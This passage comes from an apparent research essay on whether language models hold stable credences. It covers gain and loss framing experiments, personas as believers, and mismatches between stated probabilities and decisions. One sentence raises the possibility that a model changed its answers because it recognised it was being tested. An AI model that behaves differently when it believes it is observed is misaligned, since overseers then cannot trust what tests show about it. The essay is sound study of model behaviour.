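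Fragmentation theorists disagree about whether fragmentation is a defect. Lewis's example makes it look like one, but Andy Egan argued in 2008 that it can be better than unity even for a mind with unlimited processing power. If some ways of forming beliefs are automatic and often wrong, keeping the beliefs they produce apart from the rest limits how far the errors spread. A model trained on billions of unreliable sentences might benefit for a similar reason, although a patient who gets different advice from each fragment would not.

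### What the credence would belong to

Two answers contradict each other only if the same believer gives both. Most framing experiments put each version of a question in a new conversation, so it matters whether the believer is the model as a whole or something that exists only within one conversation. Chalmers considers several candidates for the believer, and Beckmann and Butlin add two based on personas, which are stable characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits.

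| Candidate | What it is | Would it answer both of two separate conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and trained weights | Yes |
| Hardware instance | A particular machine running the model for a time | Only if both happen to run on that machine |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines | No |
| Thread | One conversation, even if the software switches models partway through | No |
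| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance during which one persona is active | No |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a model that produce a given persona wherever it appears | Yes, if both conversations involve the same persona |

Chalmers rejects the model as the holder of beliefs because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. He also rejects the hardware, because a conversation can move between machines and one machine can handle many conversations at once. He settles on the thread, which persists even when a service passes a conversation from a standard model to a reasoning model.

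If the believer is a thread or a virtual instance, the answers 0.70 and 0.40 come from different believers, and are no more incoherent than the answers of two doctors who disagree. This weakens the argument that incoherent answers show there is no credence, but it doesn't remove the framing effect. The two believers had the same weights and the same notes, so the wording must still have influenced what one or both of them believed or said. The credence would also last no longer than the conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that different instances with the same weights still tended to have similar beliefs, even after different reasoning.

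Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread because models carry forward information that may not appear in the text. Through a mechanism called attention, a model processes each token using stored results from earlier ones. When Claude was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", researchers found that it represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. If another model had taken over halfway, it would have received the written words but not this plan. Likewise, an estimate that a model formed while reading a patient's notes could influence its later words without appearing in the text, and a replacement model would have to form its own.

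The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even these links are too weak, and that the character people seem to be talking to is an illusion. On that view, there is no lasting believer to hold a stable credence. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than the transcript does. Keeling and Street (2026) also argue against Birch in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, where they defend the idea that characters in conversations can have minds.

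The case for attributing beliefs to personas starts with how companies train assistants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes the assistant as a character that the model simulates, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. Beckmann and Butlin tested how a persona persists in Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation where the model had drifted into claiming to be conscious. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the model's stored results for its own earlier words slightly towards the assistant persona, without changing the text, and it called itself a language model all ten times. These preliminary results suggest that a model's current persona depends partly on its own past internal states.

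Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that an internal signal for truth can depend on the active persona. If so, changing the persona might change the credence, and on the instance-persona view it would also change who holds it. Critics can reply that the new persona would still have access to everything the old one had computed. A man whose character changes after a brain injury normally counts as the same man, partly because he keeps his memories.

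Other evidence suggests that some beliefs belong to the underlying model rather than the persona. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports training ten models on immediate reactions that express a single core belief. The models' other choices shifted towards the same belief, and the shift persisted when they played different roles. It seems natural to attribute such a belief to the weights. Beckmann and Butlin similarly describe a study in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed mostly the same.

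Framing effects are harder to reconcile with stable beliefs if the believer is the model or a model-persona. The same assistant normally answers both versions of a question, and changing "succeed" to "fail" seems unlikely to replace it with another character. Its two answers would then conflict, and anyone defending the claim that it has stable beliefs would need to appeal to distortion, fragmentation or information in the wording.

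Experimenters can make the result depend less on this choice by splitting a conversation after the model has read and reasoned about the case, then asking one copy about success and the other about failure. The copies share weights, persona, notes and reasoning up to the split, so any credence the model had already formed should influence both answers.

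## How far gain and loss wording changes what models choose and advise

Several of these accounts of belief allow some inconsistency, so the size and regularity of framing effects matter. *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, an early study by Binz and Schulz (2023), tested GPT-3 on classic problems and found a framing effect. GPT-3 is now only of historical interest, and its training data may have included these famous problems. Later experiments use new scenarios and many more models, although some change more than the wording between the gain and loss versions.

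### Sure things and gambles

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand ran an experiment that stayed close to the original disease problem. They collected 11,519 choices from six models in four scenarios: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, the safe option keeps one third of what is at risk, and the gamble keeps everything or nothing. Every scenario has a gain version and a loss version, so each topic counts equally in both frames. The models either chose without further information or could first open up to a set limit of two, three or four of seven information cards.

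| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss | Framing gap without cards | Gap with up to 2 cards | Gap with up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

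(The gaps come from unrounded shares, so some differ by a point from the rounded ones.)

Without cards, all six models gambled far more often under loss wording, as people do. The prompts demanded a single letter and the researchers switched off Gemini's reasoning step, so the models answered immediately, and the table doesn't show what they would choose after thinking.

With two cards the gap was smaller in every model, though GPT-4o-mini's later grew larger than it was at the start. This doesn't show that information in itself reduces framing effects. Most of the card details count against the gamble, so a model that leans towards the gamble under loss wording is given mostly reasons against it. The task format also changed, since models with cards answered in two steps instead of one.

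The gap between frames can also shrink without the framing effect weakening, because the same change in d, the safe option's score minus the gamble's, changes the share of safe choices less when that share is already close to 100%. Chandramouli and Gernand's regressions estimate how far loss wording lowered the log odds of a safe choice, which correspond to d. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the drop was 2.1 both without cards and with four, although the second estimate is imprecise. The cards may simply have made the safe option more attractive in both frames. In Qwen3 235B, two cards did weaken the framing effect, cutting the drop from 5.2 to 0.4, but with four cards the drop was back up to 3.3.

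For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from one version of one scenario, the outbreak described in terms of deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs of that version and GPT-4o in 66%, and both chose it in at least 96% of runs everywhere else. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the two outbreak versions may not be exact complements. The introduction says that the outbreak will "affect" 600 people, and the gain version says only how many the programme saves, so a reader could suppose that some of the others will be ill and recover. The loss version says that 400 people will die, which is a worse outcome. This can't explain the whole effect, because without cards every model showed a gap of at least 23 points on the four original scenarios, which don't include the version about deaths.

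The gap also changed when the researchers paraphrased the original scenarios without changing the frame or the numbers. Without cards, it varied by between 7 and 50 points across versions, depending on the model. Sampling noise accounts for some of that variation, but not for 50 points. If defenders of the distortion view describe the frame as a fixed push towards the gamble, they have to explain why a paraphrase changes the size of the push.

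Choices alone can also hide a large framing effect. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. On a classic framing problem, Jev picked the certain option in 100% of responses under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, but the probability it gave to the gamble was on average 34 percentage points higher under loss wording. Jev chooses whichever option it gives the higher probability, so the shift changed its choice only when the gamble overtook the certain option.

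In an edited version of the problem, Jev chose the certain option every time, and loss wording lowered the probability it gave to choosing the gamble by about 11 points. Loss wording had the opposite effect on the original problem, which has the same form, so a constant lean towards risk under loss wording could not produce both results. These probabilities describe Jev's preference between the options, not its credences about what will happen.

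### Whether models are imitating people

Models are trained on much text about framing effects, so they might show one because that text describes how people respond. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B. The model chose the sure option nearly every time under both gain and loss wording when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, that choice fell to 38% of runs under loss wording but was still 99% under gain wording.

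The name had a larger effect, at 79 points, on invented scenarios unrelated to medicine than on the textbook problem, which suggests that it didn't simply remind the model of the published percentages. The model apparently applied a general idea of how framing works. The study couldn't determine whether it did so because it understood the framing effect or because it recognised that it was in a test. In either case, the gap wouldn't show that the wording had disturbed the model's own estimate or preference, since without the name the same model barely responded to the frame.

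Chandramouli and Gernand used new scenarios and didn't mention framing, but they began their prompts by telling each model that it was "a participant in a decision-making study". A model could have taken this as a request to answer as a typical human participant would. Running the same scenarios without that sentence would show whether it affected the answers.

### Advice about a stated probability

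*Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, from October 2026, tests requests for advice, which people make of models more often than they ask them to choose between two rescue programmes. It covers 240 situations in health, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights. In one, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The user says either that there is a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome or that there is a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one, then asks what to do. Each situation appears with four levels of probability and in gain, loss and neutral wordings, for a total of 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at a temperature of 0.

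The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of the 6,644 complete sets. In 98% of these cases the change was to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of all complete sets switched between "yes" and "no".

The low rate of reversals is weak evidence that models' advice is stable. With three possible answers there are two cut-offs, and a moderate shift in them will rarely carry a case across both. Suppose a model says "no" below a 35% chance of success, "yes" above 55%, and "uncertain" in between, and loss wording raises both cut-offs by ten points. If it is tested at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, its advice changes from "uncertain" to "no" at 40% and from "yes" to "uncertain" at 60%, so half of its answers change without a reversal.

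The changes mostly went in the direction this example predicts. In 1,301 sets the advice went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts account for 92% of all changes. This pattern fits the distortion view, under which a frame should push answers in a consistent direction, but it is not decisive, because a model that improvised every answer might also become more cautious after reading about failure.

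The wording changed the models' explanations as well as their one-word verdicts. Three people rated 140 pairs of responses without knowing which frame had produced which answer. On a five-point scale, they rated the action as sounding riskier in responses to loss wording (3.51) than in responses to gain wording (3.24). Loss wording also raised the models' own risk ratings by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, phrased as an "80% chance that it will not" work, but by only 0.11 when the chance of success was 80%.

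These results don't show that the models' credences changed, because the prompts supplied the probability of success. The user's wording may also reveal information, such as existing doubts about the investment, although advice that follows the user's mood has obvious drawbacks.

GPT-4o-mini was the least stable model, changing its advice in 63% of sets. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed theirs in 33%, GPT-4.1-mini in 29%, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 23%, and Qwen3-VL-235B in 22%. The ranking also depended on the phrasing. In a smaller test with conversational versions of 32 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice 14% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice 32%.

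### What happens when the prompt states both probabilities

The same study used those 32 scenarios to look for ways to make the advice more consistent. It tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked each question three times to measure ordinary variation. Repeating a prompt word for word changed the recommendation in 7.1% of comparisons, and switching between gain and loss wording changed it in 34.2%. When the prompts stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the rate of changes from switching the wording fell to 6.7%.

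This result doesn't establish the distortion view's explanation, that a model given both probabilities recovers a single estimate and so gives the same advice whichever frame it started from. The study's appendix shows that the researchers converted the gain statement and the loss statement into the same sentence, which gives the chance of a positive outcome first and the chance of no positive outcome second. If nothing else in the prompt differs, the model is answering an identical question twice.

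The 6.7% is therefore best understood as a second measurement of how much the advice varies between repeated runs, which explains why it is so close to 7.1%. A model with no credences would produce the same result, because a system that builds its answers from the wording will usually give the same answer to the same wording. So the technique can't help decide whether a model's answers come from credences, but designers of advice services can still use it by rewriting users' questions in a standard form before the model reads them.

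A more informative test would state both probabilities in each version and vary only the emphasis, for example by changing whether the chance of success or failure comes first. If the advice then agreed across versions as often as it does across repeated runs of the same prompt, the original gap would probably have come from leaving out one of the probabilities. If the advice still differed more than it does across repeated runs, the model would be responding to emphasis even when given both figures.

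The study's other remedy kept the two wordings different but added an instruction for the models to work out both probabilities and base their advice on them, whatever the phrasing. Changes in advice fell from 34.2% to 22.8%, which is still more than three times the variation between repeated runs.

The instruction could have had a limited effect even if the models held a single estimate, because they had probably already made the easy step from a 40% chance of failure to a 60% chance of success. A model can correctly estimate a 60% chance of success and still give failure more weight when the user mentions it. That would be a change in the decision threshold, which an instruction about arithmetic does not address. The instruction also told the models to point out missing information, which could have affected how often they answered "uncertain".

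### Reasoning models and reversed payoffs

Much of the evidence for the claim that reasoning removes framing effects comes from *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles. The models included GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, and DeepSeek's Chat and R1 models. The rest were open-weight Qwen and Olmo models, some of them saved partway through training.

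The reasoning models appeared almost indifferent to gain and loss framing, while the conversational models were highly sensitive to it. Among the commercial models, the choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an ideal agent that always maximises its expected payoff, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models.

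However, Ge and her colleagues changed the outcomes themselves, not just the wording. In one of their gain problems, the options are a 33% chance of winning 100 and a 34% chance of winning 96. The loss version keeps the same odds and amounts but turns the wins into losses. A sensible agent should usually change its choice between the two versions. In this example, the first option has a slightly larger average payoff (33 against 32.64), which makes it slightly better for gains and slightly worse for losses.

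The measure of consistency takes this into account. For each problem it is

1 − |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|,

where p_gain and p_loss are the shares of runs in which the model picks the first option. An agent that maximises its expected payoff always picks the first option in the gain version and never in the loss version. It scores 1 − |1 − 1| = 1. A model that picks the first option in both versions scores 0, although its choice never changed.

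Prospect theory's typical decision maker does just as well on this measure. Another pair offers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. Many people would take the certain gain but, in the loss version, gamble to avoid the certain loss. For them p_gain is 0 and p_loss is 1, so they too score 1 − |0 − 0| = 1. A pattern that counts as a framing effect in the disease problem thus gets a perfect score here. This may be why the 360 people scored as less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

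The experiment shows that reasoning models can work out which of two gambles pays more on average, and that they reliably choose it. It does not show whether they would make the same choice if the wording changed but the outcomes did not.

There is little direct evidence on whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to framing, and it is mixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning in four families, using Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. The models answered 30 questions about management decisions that test for six biases, including framing. The reasoning version was not less biased in any of the families. Across all four, irrelevant features shifted the reasoning versions' answers more than the others', by 3% of the answer scale, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Longer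 reasoning did not reliably reduce bias either.

On the framing questions, all seven models moved in the opposite direction from people. If models simply absorbed human biases from text and then reasoned their way out of them, we would not expect this reversal. But there were only five framing questions, the comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models pools all six biases, and some of the reasoning was very short. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens on average, whatever limit Kraishan requested. Kraishan also cites earlier work by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, resisted framing better than others.

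### Why GPT-5 still changed its advice

GPT-5 is a reasoning model, yet its recommendations changed in a third of the sets in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. The most likely explanation is that the model can calculate the better of two gambles, while a request for advice often has no answer it can calculate. For example, a 33% chance of 100 has an expected value of 33, slightly more than the 32.64 for a 34% chance of 96. If the model multiplies correctly, it will choose the first gamble whatever else the prompt contains.

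A 60% chance of success is not enough information to decide whether to put $8,000 into a friend's startup. The decision also depends on how much the investor stands to gain and how badly they would miss the money, which the prompt omits. The model has to make assumptions about both, and these determine how likely success must be for investing to be worthwhile. If it assumes that failure would be as bad as success would be good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, and it should advise investing. If it assumes that failure would be twice as bad, the threshold is 2/(1 + 2), or 67%, and it should advise against. A model can therefore reason carefully and accept the same odds whether the prompt mentions a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of failure, and still give different advice because the mention of failure led it to assume that failure would be worse.

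Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the near-perfect maximisers in Ge and colleagues' gambles, but it changed its advice in 33% of sets when the question was open-ended. This comparison is imperfect because only the advice experiment allowed "uncertain" as an answer and only the gambles reversed the payoffs. A better experiment would give the same model the startup question with and without a full statement of the user's finances and tolerance for risk. If the explanation is right, the framing gap should shrink when the model has fewer details to fill in.

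A model can calculate expected values correctly and still be influenced by framing when the options are equal. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave models three options with the same expected value: a certain gain of half a point, a 50% chance of one point, and a 25% chance of two. He estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time in his military scenarios, yet it still took more risks in the loss versions. Once it had found that the options were equal on average, it had to choose on other grounds, such as deterrence or the danger of escalation, and the story influenced which of these it emphasised.

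### Stories that change the situation

Many of Payne's results compare different situations rather than different wordings of the same facts. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking on business, career, sporting and international scenarios. In the sporting scenario, the model coaches a team with two minutes left in a championship game. The models chose the all-out attack 0.8% of the time when the scores were level (the gain version) and 85.6% of the time when the team was 15 points behind (the loss version).

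A human coach would do the same, because cautious play makes sense in a tied game but guarantees defeat for a team that is 15 points down. GPT-4o gave this reason when it chose to attack. The versions attach the same numbers to the options but describe different situations, so a stable set of beliefs and values would lead to different choices.

The military scenarios come closer to a pure change of wording. In a border dispute, both versions describe foreign troops in a region that the leader's country claims. The loss version presents this as a threat to the nation's territory, and the gain version as an opportunity to extend control. The models sent a matching force, the medium-risk option, in 75% of the loss runs and 32% of the gain runs. In almost all the other runs, they chose negotiation, the safe option. But the loss version also says that the land rightfully belongs to the leader's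 country, which is a reason to resist, so the two versions still differ in more than wording.

Payne concludes that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but his tables support this only if the championship game is excluded. In that game, the loss version raised the average choice by 1.40 to 1.84 on a risk scale from 0 to 2, depending on the model. In the international scenarios, it raised the average by at most 0.64. The loss version of the career scenario had the opposite effect, as all five models became more cautious when their industry was in decline. The two models that reasoned at length were no less susceptible to framing than the others.

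When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, GPT-4o and o3 reported indifference between the options in nearly every run, in both the gain and loss versions. When forced to choose, they always took the certain option. Payne infers that the bias is in the language. But o3's published working treats the value of a gain or loss as strictly proportional to its size, which makes indifference the correct answer. Switching to notation removed the story and also fixed how the outcomes were valued, so either change could have eliminated the framing effect.

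*Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky, 2025) departs further from the strict definition. Its dataset, WildFrame, contains 1,000 sentences from Amazon reviews, each with an added clause with the opposite sentiment. The paper's example is "I won the highest prize", which becomes "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way". People and eleven models judged whether each extended sentence was positive or negative overall. The models came from the GPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and the most recent OpenAI model was GPT-5-mini.

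Every model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher. People and nearly all of the models were swayed more by a cheerful clause added to a complaint than by a complaint added to praise. Lior and colleagues say they define framing broadly, so that it includes new information. Losing all one's friends is new information, and a reader should respond to it. The study is good evidence that models weigh mixed messages somewhat as people do, but it can't test whether they hold stable beliefs, because the facts change along with the wording.

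### Effects that come from the scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation between templates came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers as wrong when the model phrased them unexpectedly. Scores varied much less when another language model judged whether each answer was right. The automatic count in Elkins and Chun's study of moral dilemmas had a similar fault.

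Hua and colleagues studied questions with correct answers and did not test gain and loss wording, so their result is a reason to check a study's methods but does not show that those methods cause framing gaps. The concern barely applies to Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, because the models answered with a single letter and almost never needed a second attempt.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave models from several families two logically equivalent versions of a voting task. The models chose option B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses to one version and in 68.8% of 1,640 responses to the other. In the first version, 98 responses did not follow the instructions. Even if all of these had been votes for B, the share would rise only to 10.2%, and the gap would still be more than 58 percentage points.

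The answers a study allows can also affect the framing gap it measures. Nearly all the changes in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* involved "uncertain", so a version that allowed only "yes" and "no" would have produced different results. It might have found fewer changes if the models had resolved their doubts the same way in both frames, or many outright reversals if they had not. Models' tendency to favour particular words in yes-no questions would also have affected the results. A figure of 30% for three-way advice is therefore not comparable with a figure of 30 points for a choice between two options.

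### The newest models

The most recent general-purpose models in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and both changed their advice in about 23% of sets. The leading models of late 2026 are considerably more capable, and no published experiment seems to have tested them on gain and loss wording. Chandramouli and Gernand tested models that were already old, so gaps of 60 or 70 points may be a poor guide to the models people use now.

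Potash found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 give nearly coherent probabilities, which suggests that newer models might also be less sensitive to framing. But a model could put the chance of success at 60% and the chance of failure at 40% every time, and still recommend the treatment only to the patient who asked about success. To detect this, researchers have to ask for the probability separately from the decision.

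## Whether framing moves the credence or the decision made from it

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) separated the credence from the decision by giving each model the same evidence twice. First they described a case, such as a student's academic record, asked how likely an event was without mentioning actions or payoffs, and averaged five answers. Then, in a new conversation, they presented the same evidence with two possible actions and their payoffs, and recorded a new probability and the model's choice.

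If the second probability differs from the first by more than random variation, the added text has affected the model's estimate. If the probability stays the same but the choice doesn't follow from it, the error is in the decision.

### The threshold and the dropout case

To check whether a choice follows from a probability, researchers need the decision threshold, which has the same form as in the doctor's choice about treatment. If c_FP is the cost of acting when the event doesn't happen (a false positive) and c_FN is the cost of holding back when it does (a false negative), acting is cheaper on average when p, the probability of the event, is above

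p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

In one case, a 27-year-old student without a scholarship has passed none of nine courses, and an adviser must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so p* is 100/1,100, or 0.091.

Suppose a model that has seen only the student's record puts the chance of dropping out at 0.30 (an optimistic figure for this student, chosen for simplicity). Since 0.30 is well above 0.091, the model should offer support. Now suppose it holds back once the payoffs appear. If its probability has fallen to 0.08, its credence moved, and holding back is the right choice given the new figure. If it still gives 0.30, the error is in the decision. Both errors can also occur together, as when the probability falls to 0.15, which is still above 0.091, and the model holds back.

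Yamin and colleagues wrote each decision in eight ways without changing the threshold. Four of them would look like this for the student:

| Framing | What the prompt offers | Acting is better when |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Support costs 100 and averts a loss of 1,100 if the student would have dropped out | 1,100p > 100 |
| Betting | A bet on the student dropping out wins 1,000 or loses a stake of 100 | 1,000p > 100(1 − p) |
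| Contingency | A fee of 1,100 only if the student drops out, in place of a certain fee of 100 | 1,100p > 100 |
| Loss ratio | Missing a dropout is ten times as costly as acting needlessly | 10p > 1 − p |

All four conditions reduce to p > 0.091, a threshold the prompts never state, so the model has to work it out. These framings differ more than gain and loss wordings usually do, because they also change the story and the form of the payoffs.

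### Measuring the two errors

Belief distortion error is the average absolute difference between a model's probability with payoffs and its average probability without them. If the probability falls from 0.30 without payoffs to 0.08 with them, the difference is 0.22. The measure compares a model's estimates only with each other, so a model with very inaccurate estimates can score zero if payoffs don't change them.

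Even a model that ignored the payoffs would score above zero, because its answers vary between runs. Yamin and colleagues estimated how much error this variation would produce by itself, which they call the sampling-noise floor. If σ_C is the standard deviation of repeated answers with payoffs and σ_A is the standard deviation without them, the floor is

√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5).

The formula divides by 5 because the first probability is an average of five answers. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, converts a standard deviation into an average absolute difference, assuming a normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 0.10, the floor is about 0.09. A measured error of 0.20 then leaves an excess of √(0.20² − 0.09²), or about 0.18.

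Belief-conditional decision error is the share of choices that conflict with the probability given in the same response. In the dropout case, holding back is an error if the response gives a probability of 0.30, but not if it gives 0.08. A model that adjusted its probability to suit its choice would therefore score perfectly on this measure but badly on belief distortion.

### What six small models did

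Yamin and colleagues tested three Gemma 4 models and three Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on 200 cases from 20 subjects, including loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures. When the models had to answer without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted the probability they had just given, compared with half if they had chosen at random. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

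The probabilities also moved. Excess belief distortion ranged from 0.16 to 0.24, more than enough to change many decisions. Step-by-step reasoning cut the decision error to between 5% and 8% in the three most consistent models, but excess distortion with reasoning or a worked example still ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. These models' answers do not fit the simplest form of the distortion view, in which the credence stays fixed and only the decision goes wrong.

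The prompts may have exaggerated both errors. The first question names the event, as in "What is the probability that the student drops out?" The direct decision prompts mention the event when they describe the payoffs, but they end with a blank labelled only "Probability", which a model could fill with its confidence in its own choice. If it held back and wrote 0.90 to mean it was 90% sure of that choice, the answer would count as both a large change in belief and a bad decision. The instructions for step-by-step reasoning do specify the probability that the event occurs, so this misreading is less likely to explain the distortion that remained with reasoning.

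### Adding payoffs and changing the frame

Belief distortion error measures how far a model's estimate moves when payoffs appear, not how much the estimate differs between frames. Imagine two models that both give 0.50 before they see any payoffs. Once payoffs appear, one gives 0.30 under all eight framings, and the other gives 0.30 under four of them and 0.70 under the rest. Both have a distortion error of 0.20, but the first model's estimates show no framing effect, while the second's show a gap of 0.40.

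Researchers would have to compare probabilities across framings of the same case with the same costs to isolate the effect of the framing, and change only the costs to isolate the effect of the stakes. The experiment allows both comparisons because it presents each case with five pairs of costs in all eight framings, but the main figures for the untrained models average over both the costs and the framings.

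The second half of the experiment is more informative about framing. Yamin and colleagues trained the models to keep the probability they had given without payoffs and to choose the action it implied. The training did not teach the models which events had happened. Yamin and colleagues left some framings and subjects out of the training, then tested the models on both the material they had trained on and the material left out.

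When the trained models answered without reasoning, unfamiliar framings raised excess belief distortion by at most 0.02, while unfamiliar subjects doubled or tripled it. Decisions were more sensitive to framing than to subject. Unfamiliar subjects changed the decision error by no more than 0.03 in five of the six models and lowered it in the sixth. But when training had left out a whole class of similar framings, such as both betting and trading, 16% to 43% of choices on those framings contradicted the stated probability.

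A new frame mainly disrupted the decision, as the distortion view predicts. Part of this pattern may follow from what the models learned. The evidence about the student is word for word the same in every framing, so a model trained to base its probability on that passage and ignore the payoffs can do so whatever story follows. A new subject, however, changes the evidence itself. The result shows that a small model can learn to keep the frame from affecting its estimates, but not that untrained models already do so.

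### Whether stated probabilities match actions in other models

An earlier study from the same group, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested larger models on four diagnosis tasks. It asked for a probability and a diagnosis in separate conversations and checked whether the probability captured all the information the model used to make the diagnosis. Suppose a model gives many patients a 0.30 chance of heart disease. If 40% of those it diagnoses with heart disease have it, compared with 20% of the others, the diagnosis contains information that is missing from the probability.

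All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though often by a small margin. Knowing the model's diagnosis as well as its probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Some of the failure is compatible with a stable credence. For example, a model would also fail if it rounded 0.27 and 0.33 to 0.30 but used the unrounded estimates to make its diagnoses.

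*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger mismatch when seven models bet on real forecasting questions. Each model first gave a probability, then saw the market's odds and placed a bet. No model chose the side favoured by its own probability more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often chose the wrong side in more than half of their bets.

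Seeing the market's odds might reasonably change a model's estimate, but it should rarely reverse its bet. If a model's probability is 0.70 and the market's is 0.40, the good bet is "yes". If the model partly defers to the market and lowers its estimate to 0.50, it should still bet "yes", but stake less. A more plausible explanation for reversed bets is that models sometimes back the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one. At a probability of 0.70 and a market price of 0.85, "yes" is likely but overpriced, so the good bet is "no". Most of the models passed a preliminary test with a fair coin, but that test could not reveal this mistake because neither side is likelier.

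The models' bets were fairly stable, with their directions correlating at around 90% when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising expected money to a more cautious one. Something consistent therefore guided the models' choices, but their stated probabilities matched it poorly. Pal and colleagues suspect that both the methods for eliciting confidence and the models' inconsistency cause this mismatch.

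In other experiments, the stated probability held steady but the decision failed to respond to the stakes. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or abstain. Models gained 1 point for a correct answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining, so they should have answered only if their confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' confidence barely changed, but they also kept answering almost every question. On one set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 67% at penalties of 10 or more, and its decisions matched its own confidence only 26% of the time.

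More capable models can adjust their thresholds. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely patients were to need emergency care and, separately, whether to send them to hospital. They told the models how many times worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit, then inferred the ratio the models had applied from their choices. GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratio closely even with minimal reasoning. Claude Fable 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning hardly adjusted.

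When the prompt did not state these costs, the models behaved as if they had very different priorities. A frame could therefore change the threshold without changing the credence. The small models in the October experiment were also bad at noticing missing costs. When asked to answer without reasoning, they correctly identified which costs, if any, the prompt had left out only 11% to 43% of the time. Always answering "none" would have scored 50%, because half of the prompts left out nothing.

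### Fixing the probability in the prompt

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found that writing the probability into the prompt changes how models weigh the outcomes. This makes it harder to isolate the decision by giving models the probability instead of having them estimate it. The researchers let models diagnose a patient as ill, diagnose the patient as healthy, or decline to decide, and inferred from the choices how much weight each model seemed to give to avoiding each kind of error.

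Without a probability in the prompt, some models declined to make a diagnosis in almost every case. They made more diagnoses when the prompt included their own earlier estimate, as if declining now carried a larger penalty. With high reasoning, a single set of penalties explained 75% of GPT-5's choices without the number and all of them with it. Supplying a number therefore seems to change how the model decides as well as fixing the credence, so a framing gap measured with stated probabilities may differ in size from one measured when the model makes its own estimate.

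### A probability of choosing is not a credence

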